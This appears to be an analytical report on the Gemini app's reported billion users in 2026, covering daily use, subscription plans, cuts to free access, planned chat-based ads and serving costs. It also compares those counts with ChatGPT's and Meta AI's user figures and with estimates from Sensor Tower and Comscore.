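The first row is a cautious minimum, since it assumes the app gained 100 million monthly users in four months but no daily users. The true number could be lower only if daily use had fallen since March, perhaps because schools had closed for the summer. The second row seems more likely. Sensor Tower's estimate for India in November 2025 was also about 14%, though it covers one country and uses a different method.

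Most Gemini users still used the app only occasionally in July 2026. On an average day, 14% of monthly users opened it, which means that at most 11% could have used it every day. For every 100 monthly users, 14 a day makes 420 days of use in a 30-day month. Each user must account for at least one of those days, so if 11 people used the app daily, the other 89 would have opened it on only about one day each.

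No later count of daily users is available. If the ratio of daily to monthly users was still 14% when the app reached a billion monthly users, it had about 140 million daily users.

### What people do with the app

Google has not published a breakdown of what people ask Gemini. It has given figures for a few activities, and the largest is for images.

Less than 1% of the app's users could be making all 150 million images a day, which average out to about 4.5 a month per user. In April 2026, Google let people with free accounts make up to 20 images a day, and subscribers to its most expensive plan up to 1,000. At the free limit, 7.5 million people could have made all 150 million.

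The real distribution is surely less extreme, because few people reach their limit every day. But someone who makes 40 birthday invitations in an afternoon adds as much to the average as nine typical users supposedly do in a month.

Of school-related requests, 38% include an attachment, such as a photo of a worksheet. Google did not say what share of all requests concern school, so the number of students using the app could be 50 million or 300 million.

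The number of people making videos each day rose 40% between May and July 2026, probably from a small base. In April, free accounts could not make videos, and subscribers could make two to five a day, depending on their plan. Google still listed video generation as a benefit of its paid plans in December. Unless Google temporarily opened the new video model to everyone, most of the people making videos were subscribers, including those who had received a subscription free.

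Google is also promoting agents, which carry out tasks with several steps. In July, Pichai said that users "love" two such features, Daily Brief and a personalised agent called Gemini Spark. In October, he said that people were using the app for "complex, multi-step agentic queries", as Rijo reports. He gave no figures either time. Daily Brief comes only with a paid plan, so it can't account for many of the app's billion users.

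### What the subscriptions cost

The table shows US prices and the models available in the app on 6 December 2026, according to Google's *Get more out of Gemini*. Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon are versions of Gemini 4, Google's newest generation of models.

| Plan | Monthly price | Usage limit | Gemini 4 models in the app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | Standard | Google's system selects a model |
| AI Plus | $4.99 | 2 times the free limit | Hydrogen |
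| AI Pro | $19.99 | 4 times the free limit | Hydrogen and Neon |
| AI Ultra | $99.99 or $199.99 | 20 or 80 times the free limit | Hydrogen, Neon and Carbon |

Google has cut the price of AI Plus, its cheapest plan, by more than a third since August, when SiliconANGLE reported it as $7.99.

Since 17 May 2026, Google has based adults' usage limits on computing work rather than the number of questions. A long conversation uses more of the allowance than a short one, and images, videos and research reports use more than ordinary text. The allowance refreshes every five hours until the person reaches a weekly limit. Google doesn't say how large the standard allowance is, so Pro subscribers know they get four times as much as free users but not how many questions or pictures that covers.

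Google has not published how many people pay. A count of subscribers would not show how many subscribe mainly for Gemini, because the plans include other services. AI Pro comes with five terabytes of storage and, in some countries, a YouTube subscription with fewer ads.

### What changed for free accounts

Google has reduced free access several times as demand grew. In 2025, free users could make up to 100 images a day and send five daily prompts to Gemini 2.5 Pro, then the strongest model in the app, according to 9to5Google's *Google details Gemini's daily prompt and image gen/edit usage limits*. After Gemini 3 came out that November, Google replaced the fixed number of Pro prompts with "Basic access", which it did not define. BGR's *Google Just Nerfed Gemini's Free Tier Thanks To Gemini 3's Popularity* attributes the cut to high demand. By April 2026, the image limit had fallen to 20 a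 day.

The next reduction came on 9 October 2026, when free users began to lose the menu for choosing a model. *Free Gemini users now on 'Auto' models as app adds thinking levels* (Li, 2026) reports that Google moved them to an "Auto" setting, which selects the model for them. Most tasks go to Flash-Lite, the lightest model, but the system can still use the stronger Flash and Pro models when it determines that a task needs them, according to PCWPlus' Hungarian report *Az ingyenes Geminiben a Google kiveszi a kezedből az irányítást*. Rijo therefore slightly overstates the change in describing it as leaving free users with only Flash-Lite.

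Google's own description of the free plan added to the confusion. On 25 November, Google still advertised the plan as "Access to our Flash-Lite model". By 6 December, it had changed the description to "Auto model selection".

A free user who asks for a synonym will probably get an answer from Flash-Lite. If they then ask for help with a difficult statistics problem, the system may switch to a stronger model, but they can't select it themselves. The change matters more to a student who had always selected Pro for mathematics than to someone who mostly sets timers and asks short questions, who may not notice it.

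Free users also get some access to newer models this way. Google released Gemini 4 Hydrogen on 12 November, and Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen*, called it a "daily driver" for work with agents. Kárník (2026), in *Jak poznat, jestli vám odpovídá Gemini 4 Hydrogen?*, explains that free users get it only occasionally and unpredictably, while AI Plus subscribers have it as their main model.

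Google reserves its newest large models for subscribers. Gemini 4 Argon, released in October, was available to consumers only on the Pro and Ultra plans. Google first restricted Carbon, a stronger model, to a group of cybersecurity specialists, but by December Ultra subscribers could use it in the app.

Paid models are not always much better than free ones. On Artificial Analysis's combined intelligence test, Hydrogen scored 51 and Argon 50, according to 凤凰网's *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026), a Chinese news report. A free user whose question happens to reach Hydrogen may get an answer about as good as what subscribers paid $20 a month for in October. Subscribers pay partly to be sure which model they will get and to be allowed to use it more.

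### Advertising in the app

As of early December 2026, Google has not announced ads in the Gemini app, but it is hiring someone to build them. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, found a Google DeepMind job listing for an engineering director. The director's team would develop models that combine clues from several messages, detect when someone may want to buy something, and match that person with an advertiser's offer (Horne, 2026, *Google Gemini job listing details plans for ads based on chat context*).

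For instance, a man might ask why his tap drips, then send a photo of a worn part, then ask whether he can replace it himself. None of these messages mentions shopping, but together they suggest he will soon need a new part. An ad for one could appear below the third answer. The listing requires paid content to be clearly distinguishable from the rest.

After the Bureau contacted Google, the company changed "Ads" in the job title to "Monetization" but left the description unchanged. A spokesperson declined to comment and referred the Bureau to remarks from April.

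Google's position has shifted over the past year:

- In December 2025, Adweek reported that Google had told advertising clients about plans for ads in Gemini in 2026. Google denied it, according to ExchangeWire's *Digest* (2025), and its head of advertising said there were no current plans.
- In April 2026, Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, said that the company was open to the idea. He suggested that types of ads that worked in AI Mode could also work in the app.
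- On 26 October 2026, the privacy information for the app still stated: "Your Gemini Apps chats are not being used to show you ads." Google promised to tell users clearly if this changed.
- By early December, the job listing was public, but there was no launch date, as Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, notes.

A job listing is good evidence that Google wants to develop ads for the app, but it could still abandon the project. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) fairly describes the ads as a plan in preparation. It is still unknown whether paying subscribers would see them.

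Google promised only to announce a change, so it would break that promise only if it began using chats for ads without telling people. *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats* (Dergarabedian, 2026) is therefore wrong to say that the plan already breaks Google's public commitments on privacy. Revenue from Search and related services grew 17% in the second quarter of 2026, so Alphabet's accounts also don't support the article's claim that the ads are a response to falling income from traditional search.

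AI Mode already has ads. In October, Google extended them from the US to ten more countries, including India, Australia and Canada, and began showing them after follow-up questions in the US, according to *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026). Someone who asks both products to compare washing machines may see sponsored results in AI Mode and none in the Gemini app, even if the same model writes both answers.

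### What the app costs Google

In July, Alphabet raised its forecast for capital spending in 2026 from $180–190 billion to $195–205 billion, according to The Decoder's *Gemini's next leap depends on building "much larger base models"*. Capital spending pays for things that last, mainly data centres and the computers inside them.

This spending doesn't show what the Gemini app costs per user. It comes to about $200 for each of the billion users, but the same data centres also serve Search, YouTube and the outside companies that rent computing from Google Cloud, whose revenue grew 82% in the second quarter. Much of the equipment will also stay in use for years. Alphabet's shared spending on AI research, $7.7 billion in the third quarter, supports many products too. The company has not published the app's share of either amount.

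Google's developer prices give a rough estimate of what it costs to answer questions. Hydrogen costs developers $1.50 per million input tokens and $7.50 per million output tokens, so a 500-token question with a 500-token answer would cost a little under half a cent. If a billion people each sent 30 of these a month, the total would be $135 million a month, or about $1.6 billion a year. About 27 million AI Plus subscriptions would bring in the same amount, before subtracting the cost of serving those subscribers.

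The real cost could be much higher or lower. A model that works through a problem before answering might produce 5,000 tokens instead of 500, which would raise the total to almost $14 billion a year. Images and videos would add more. But most free questions go to a lighter model than Hydrogen, many people send far fewer than 30 a month, and Google presumably charges developers more than its own costs. Even the higher total is only about 7% of this year's capital spending, though the two are not directly comparable.

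### Whether a large free audience is worth having

Google has several reasons to want free users. It uses their conversations to improve its models, unless they turn off the Keep Activity setting. Some will later pay for a plan or see ads. Google has built other products first and made money from them later, and Pichai described its approach to AI in Search as creating the experience first, "followed by monetization".

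A free assistant also protects Google's existing business. If 100 people ask Gemini which washing machine to buy, and 40 of them would otherwise have asked a rival's chatbot, Google has kept 40 potential customers for its other services and, perhaps later, its advertisers.

The main risk in the same example is that the other 60 would otherwise have used Google Search. Google would then have paid to answer their question and lost the chance to show them an ad. Dosi reports that AI searches earn less than traditional ones, and questions in the Gemini app currently earn no advertising revenue. The growth in Search revenue suggests that any such loss has been small so far, but Search might have grown faster without Gemini.

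Free use also takes up computing capacity that Google could sell to Cloud customers. In July, Pichai said that Google was still "supply constrained", meaning that it could not meet all the demand from developers and businesses. The lost revenue doesn't appear in Alphabet's accounts, but it may be larger than the electricity bill.

Answers are getting cheaper to produce, which helps the case for free access. Pichai said in July that AI Mode's responses cost less than at any time since launch, even with more capable models. The Decoder argues that Google doesn't need its strongest models for most everyday use, and that its efficiency could become an advantage over rivals. Both points probably apply to the Gemini app, although Pichai was talking about Search.

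Google's repeated cuts to free limits are the best evidence of how it weighs these arguments. It has kept the app free for everyone but restricted images, long reasoning and large models, which cost it the most. This makes sense if most users are cheap to serve and a small minority are expensive. Someone who opens the app three or four days a month to ask a few questions costs Google very little, and the estimates of daily use suggest most users are like this.

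Such people may not earn Google much either. Advertisers pay to reach someone choosing a washing machine, not someone setting a timer, and an app can show only a few ads to a person who rarely opens it. If Google introduces ads, its income from them will depend more on how often people use the app, and how many of their questions are about things they might buy, than on the number of monthly users.

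## Comparison with ChatGPT and Meta AI

OpenAI and Meta also report at least a billion users for their assistants, ChatGPT and Meta AI. But OpenAI counts weekly users, while Google and Meta count monthly users. Meta's figure dates from 2025.

### What the companies have said

| Product | Users claimed | Period | Date of the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta AI, "across our apps" | A billion | Not stated | April 2025 |
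| Meta AI | More than a billion | Month | October 2025 |
| ChatGPT | More than 900 million | Week | February 2026 |
| OpenAI's "models" | More than a billion | Not stated | 31 July 2026 |
| ChatGPT | A billion | Week, in July | August 2026 |
| Gemini app | More than a billion | Month | 11 August 2026 |
| OpenAI's "collective" users | 1.2 billion | Week | 29 September 2026 |
| Gemini app | 1 billion or more | Month | 28 October 2026 |
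| ChatGPT | More than 1.2 billion | Week | Early December 2026 |

OpenAI has not always described its users in the same way. According to Samaa TV, its weekly user figure in August 2025 covered every ChatGPT plan, from the free one to those for companies and universities. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), published on 31 July, stated that its "models" reached more than a billion active users. Read literally, that could include people who use an OpenAI model inside another company's app. The news agency AFP, in a story carried by CTV News, took it to mean users of OpenAI's own products: ChatGPT, the programming tool Codex, and ChatGPT Work, which can use other applications.

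A week later, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had passed one billion users, in *From asking to doing* (2026), a post about how people in different countries use it. The post's wording, quoted in OODA Loop's *ChatGPT and Gemini both just passed 1 billion users*, is "more than 1 billion people are putting ChatGPT to work", which doesn't specify a period. Lindsay McCallum, an OpenAI spokesperson, told The Verge that ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users in July. OpenAI had hoped to reach that number by the end of 2025, according to Palazzolo and Woo's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Active Users Seven Months After Target*.

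The September figure comes from OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), which refers to "our collective 1.2B weekly users" without listing the products. IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026) attributes the 1.2 billion to ChatGPT and separately reports over 35 million users for ChatGPT Work and Codex. If the 1.2 billion includes those users, removing them would lower it by at most about 3%. In December, OpenAI described the 1.2 billion as ChatGPT's users, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

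The boundary between products matters more for Google because people can plan a holiday with either the Gemini app or AI Mode, and Google reports each product's users separately. OpenAI's ChatGPT does the job of both. Comparing the Gemini app with ChatGPT is fair as a comparison of two apps, but it understates how many people talk to Google's AI.

### Converting weekly users to monthly users

An assistant with a billion weekly users has at least a billion monthly users, because anyone who uses it in a given week has also used it that month. The monthly count is higher if some people skip weeks.

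A simple model shows how much an app's monthly user count can exceed its weekly count. Suppose some monthly users return every week and the rest use the app once in a 30-day month, with those visits spread evenly. Weekly users then include all the regulars and 7/30, or about 23%, of the others. The table applies this to ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users and Gemini's one billion monthly users.

| Share of monthly users who return every week | Weekly users as a share of monthly users | ChatGPT's monthly users | Gemini's weekly users |
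|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 1.2 billion | 1 billion |
| 80% | 85% | 1.4 billion | 850 million |
| 60% | 69% | 1.7 billion | 690 million |
| 40% | 54% | 2.2 billion | 540 million |
| 0% | 23% | 5.1 billion | 230 million |

The last row is impossible in practice for ChatGPT, because it would mean most of the world's internet users had tried it that month and none of them came back the following week.

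The best evidence for ChatGPT's real ratio of monthly to weekly users is from March 2025. OpenAI's Nick Turley said that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of that month (quoted in Willison, 2025). Google, in evidence for the American search case, estimated that ChatGPT had about 600 million monthly users, which gives a ratio of 1.2. This is rough, because it combines OpenAI's own count with a competitor's estimate, and people's habits may have changed since. Other estimates in circulation imply a ratio of about 1.5. With 1.2 billion weekly users, ChatGPT would have 1.44 billion monthly users at the lower ratio and 1.8 billion at the higher one.

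Neither multiplier can be applied to Gemini, because each depends on how often that app's users return. Even a reliable daily count wouldn't be enough to work out Gemini's weekly users. Suppose 14% of its monthly users open it on an average day. If 11% use it every day and the rest once a month, it has about 320 million weekly users, but if nearly everyone uses it once a week, it has almost a billion.

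Comparing Gemini's monthly users with ChatGPT's weekly users makes Gemini look closer to ChatGPT than it is. In May 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described Gemini's 900 million users as "on a par with" ChatGPT's. Gemini's figure was monthly, while ChatGPT's was weekly and already three months old.

By the autumn, ChatGPT had more weekly users than the monthly total Google had reported for Gemini. Gemini could have matched ChatGPT's monthly users only if "1B+" in Alphabet's October presentation meant at least 1.2 billion, a figure Google would have had strong reason to announce.

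### When ChatGPT reached a billion monthly users

McCallum said only that ChatGPT had passed a billion monthly users "some time ago". On 2 June, Reuters (2026) reported Sensor Tower's estimate that it did so in May 2026. In August, The Next Web gave the date as 3 June and concluded that Gemini had reached a billion ten weeks later, "on the identical measure".

The 3 June date is probably a mistake. *ChatGPT hits 1 billion monthly users faster than any app before it*, The Next Web's original report, also gives May, so 3 June is most likely the day the outlet published the story. The two figures also measure different things. Sensor Tower estimated how many people used ChatGPT's app, excluding its website, while Google announced its own count, which almost certainly includes the Gemini website.

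OpenAI's weekly figures suggest that ChatGPT passed a billion monthly users before May. It had more than 900 million weekly users in late February. If it had fewer than a billion monthly users then, more than 90% of them must have used it in a given week. The March 2025 figures suggest a share of about 83%. At that share, ChatGPT would have passed a billion monthly users when it had about 833 million weekly users, which was before late February. Gemini would then have reached a billion monthly users at least five months after ChatGPT, rather than ten weeks after.

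### Meta AI's billion

When Meta launched a separate app for Meta AI on 29 April 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the assistant had reached a billion users. In a video quoted by eNCA, he said they were using it "across our apps". Nearly all of them must have used it inside WhatsApp, Instagram, Messenger or Facebook, because the separate app was new. In October, he told investors that Meta AI had more than a billion monthly users, according to VectorShift.

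Meta evidently didn't count everyone who had access to the assistant. In the October remarks, Meta (2025) reported that 3.5 billion people used at least one of its apps every day. If Meta AI had just over a billion monthly users, roughly seven in ten people on Meta's apps didn't use it in a given month. Meta AI's total could still include many people who tapped the assistant once, perhaps while looking for something else.

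In July 2026, Zuckerberg said in Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026) that Meta AI's daily users had risen by 60% since Meta rebuilt the assistant around a new model, Muse Spark. He also said that people used it most in WhatsApp. He gave no new user total, and the monthly total would not have changed if the added daily users were existing monthly users returning more often. It is therefore unclear whether Meta AI or the Gemini app has more monthly users.

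Meta also has a separate personal agent called Muse. *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates* (Veiga, 2026) reports that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up Muse accounts by 21 October. This figure can't be added to Meta AI's monthly users, because it counts accounts rather than monthly use and many of these people probably use Meta AI too.

### How outside firms estimate use

Research firms can't see the companies' server records, so they infer use from other data. Each main method has a particular weakness for measuring the use of an assistant built into a phone.

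| Method | What the firm measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Device panel | Which apps a sample of people use | Someone who opens the assistant with the power button and never opens its app |
| App-store data | Downloads and app rankings | People whose phone came with the app |
| Web traffic | Visits to a website, estimated from samples | Everything people do in the phone app |
| Survey | What people say they use | People who don't know which assistant they are using |

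All four outside estimates could miss Marta, the imaginary owner of an Android phone in Spain. She uses the power button to set timers with Gemini, but she has never downloaded the app, doesn't visit the website, and might tell a pollster that she uses Google Assistant. ChatGPT has fewer users like her, because people generally have to open its app or website on purpose. Outside estimates are therefore likely to miss a larger share of Gemini's users than of ChatGPT's.

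A firm with a device panel scales up from its sample. If 30 of 1,000 panel members in one country use Gemini in a month, and the country has 50 million phone owners, the firm estimates 1.5 million users. This works if the panel resembles the population, which it won't if, for example, it has too few people with cheap Android phones.

Sensor Tower's panel sample contained just under 29 million ChatGPT prompts in June 2025, up from about 17 million in January, according to Bain. ChatGPT's users were sending over three billion messages a day by that August, so the sample held roughly one in 3,000 messages. That is more than enough to limit random error, but a larger sample doesn't correct for an unrepresentative mix of people.

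### Sensor Tower's estimates

Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT held 46.4% of the global market at the end of May 2026, Gemini 27.7% and Anthropic's Claude 10.3%. Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026) reports that these shares represent more than 1.1 billion, 662 million and 245 million monthly users. Google had announced over 900 million users for Gemini on 19 May, so Sensor Tower's estimate was at least 26% lower. People who reach Gemini through the power button may explain part of the difference, and Google may also define a user more loosely.

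Sensor Tower appears to have calculated these shares from the combined users of every assistant, because dividing each assistant's users by its share gives a total of about 2.4 billion in all three cases. Someone who used both ChatGPT and Gemini in May would count twice in that total, so these are not shares of people. ChatGPT's share could therefore fall below half even while it was gaining users. If Google's figure of 900 million replaced Sensor Tower's 662 million, Gemini's share would be 34% and ChatGPT's 42%.

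Using one assistant doesn't stop people from using another. Sensor Tower found that American ChatGPT users who installed Claude in early 2026 were spending only 5% less time on ChatGPT a month later, Reuters reported.

The results also depend on which forms of access a firm includes. Sensor Tower estimated that Claude had 245 million users in its market-share report, but about 56 million in the app-only figures that The Next Web published two weeks earlier. If Meta's figure of one billion was right, Meta AI should have ranked ahead of Gemini, yet Sensor Tower placed Gemini second. Its ranking must leave out most use of Meta AI inside WhatsApp and Meta's other apps.

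Sensor Tower probably undercounts ChatGPT too. ICAI's *Gemini’s monthly active user base grew 5 × faster than ChatGPT* reports Sensor Tower's estimate for November 2025 as about 810 million monthly users. OpenAI had announced 800 million weekly users a month earlier, which would mean 960 million monthly users if the monthly count is 1.2 times the weekly one.

Apptopia, another app-tracking firm, estimated that ChatGPT's share of the app market fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026 (Nolan, 2026, *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*). Sensor Tower's estimates differ but also show the share falling, with ChatGPT holding more than half of the market until January 2026.

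### Comscore's figures for the United States

The American audience measurement firm Comscore also relies on a panel, according to its *Q1 2026 AI Intelligence Report* (2026). Comscore estimates how many prompts people send as well as how many people use each assistant. Between January and June 2026, Gemini's share of US prompts across seven assistants rose from 17% to 30%, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Rijo notes that Comscore didn't disclose its panel's size or a margin of error for these figures.

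Gemini had 23% and ChatGPT had 70% in Comscore's earlier report on the first quarter, according to LatestLY's *Anthropic’s Claude Surges 1,858%, Google Gemini Gains on ChatGPT*. If the two reports use the same method, Gemini's early gains came from smaller assistants, and ChatGPT lost most of its 20 points in the spring.

ChatGPT's share of Americans' prompts fell from 70% in January to 50% in June, but the number of prompts it received may not have fallen. If Americans sent 100 prompts in January and 140 in June, ChatGPT received 70 both times. Its prompts fell only if the total grew by less than 40%, and the published shares don't show how much the total grew.

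ChatGPT's lead over Gemini is much larger on American desktop computers than it is worldwide. Comscore estimated that 33.86 million people visited ChatGPT from a desktop in March 2026, compared with 10.66 million for Gemini, a ratio of more than three to one. Sensor Tower's worldwide estimates for May give a ratio of 1.7 to one. The desktop figures leave out phones, where Gemini benefits from Android, and cover a country where iPhones are unusually common.

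From February to March, Gemini's desktop visitors rose by 29% and ChatGPT's by 19%. All seven chatbots in the ranking gained at least 9.9%. A small part of every increase may be due to March having three more days than February, which gives people almost 11% more time to make a first visit.

### Size, growth and frequency of use

ChatGPT has more weekly users, monthly users, prompts and desktop visitors than Gemini. The size of its lead depends heavily on the measure, so a claim that it is "twice as big" needs to specify which one is meant. ChatGPT was also the most preferred assistant in a YouGov survey of American adults who had used generative AI, carried out from February to July 2026. The Agile Brand Guide's *ChatGPT leads U.S. AI brand rankings, while Gemini shows momentum* quotes YouGov's Tom Fisher as saying that Gemini had "built significant momentum in a relatively short period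 of time". A preference survey avoids the problem of counting devices, but it favours well-known brands and doesn't measure use.

Gemini gained on ChatGPT in the first half of 2026, according to Sensor Tower, Comscore and the companies. Gemini's monthly users rose by a third between February and August, from 750 million to a billion. ChatGPT's weekly users rose by about 11% between February and July, from 900 million to a billion. The Next Web took this as a sign that ChatGPT had slowed and that Google was heading for "the same wall".

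ChatGPT then added about 200 million weekly users in roughly two months. The return to school may explain part of the jump, and rounding could exaggerate it. From February to the end of September, ChatGPT grew by a third, from 900 million to 1.2 billion weekly users. Gemini grew by at least a third over the same period, since its latest figure is only a minimum. If it kept adding 35 million users a month after August, it had about 1.06 billion by the end of September, 41% more than in February. Gemini probably still grew a little faster over those seven months, but it had lost most of the lead in growth it had built up by July.

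It is harder to tell how much more often people use ChatGPT. OpenAI, which has an interest in the result, claimed earlier in 2026 that ChatGPT had six times as many web visits and mobile sessions as the next largest AI app. It also claimed that people spent four times as long in ChatGPT as in that app, and four times as long as in all other AI apps combined. Both time claims can be true only if the second-largest app accounts for nearly all the time people spend in AI apps other than ChatGPT, or if OpenAI rounded heavily.

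Outside figures suggest a smaller difference. In March 2026, Americans sent an average of 4.9 prompts per conversation with ChatGPT and 4.6 with Gemini, according to Comscore, but these averages don't measure how many conversations each person has. In June, ChatGPT had about 1.7 times as many US prompts as Gemini, almost exactly the ratio of their worldwide users in Sensor Tower's May estimates. Equal ratios would mean that the average user of each sends about the same number of prompts, but this comparison sets US prompts against worldwide users. Sensor Tower's low estimate for Gemini would also make its users look more active than they are.

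OpenAI reported in July that people send about 50% more messages a day six months after signing up. If that average covers only people who still use ChatGPT, it would rise as occasional users left, even if nobody sent more messages.

The number of paying users is easier to interpret, because people rarely pay for an app they don't use. In February, OpenAI reported over 50 million individual subscribers and more than nine million paying business users. By December, more than 100 million of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users, or about 8%, were paying, according to DoNews. Google has not published the number of paying Gemini users.
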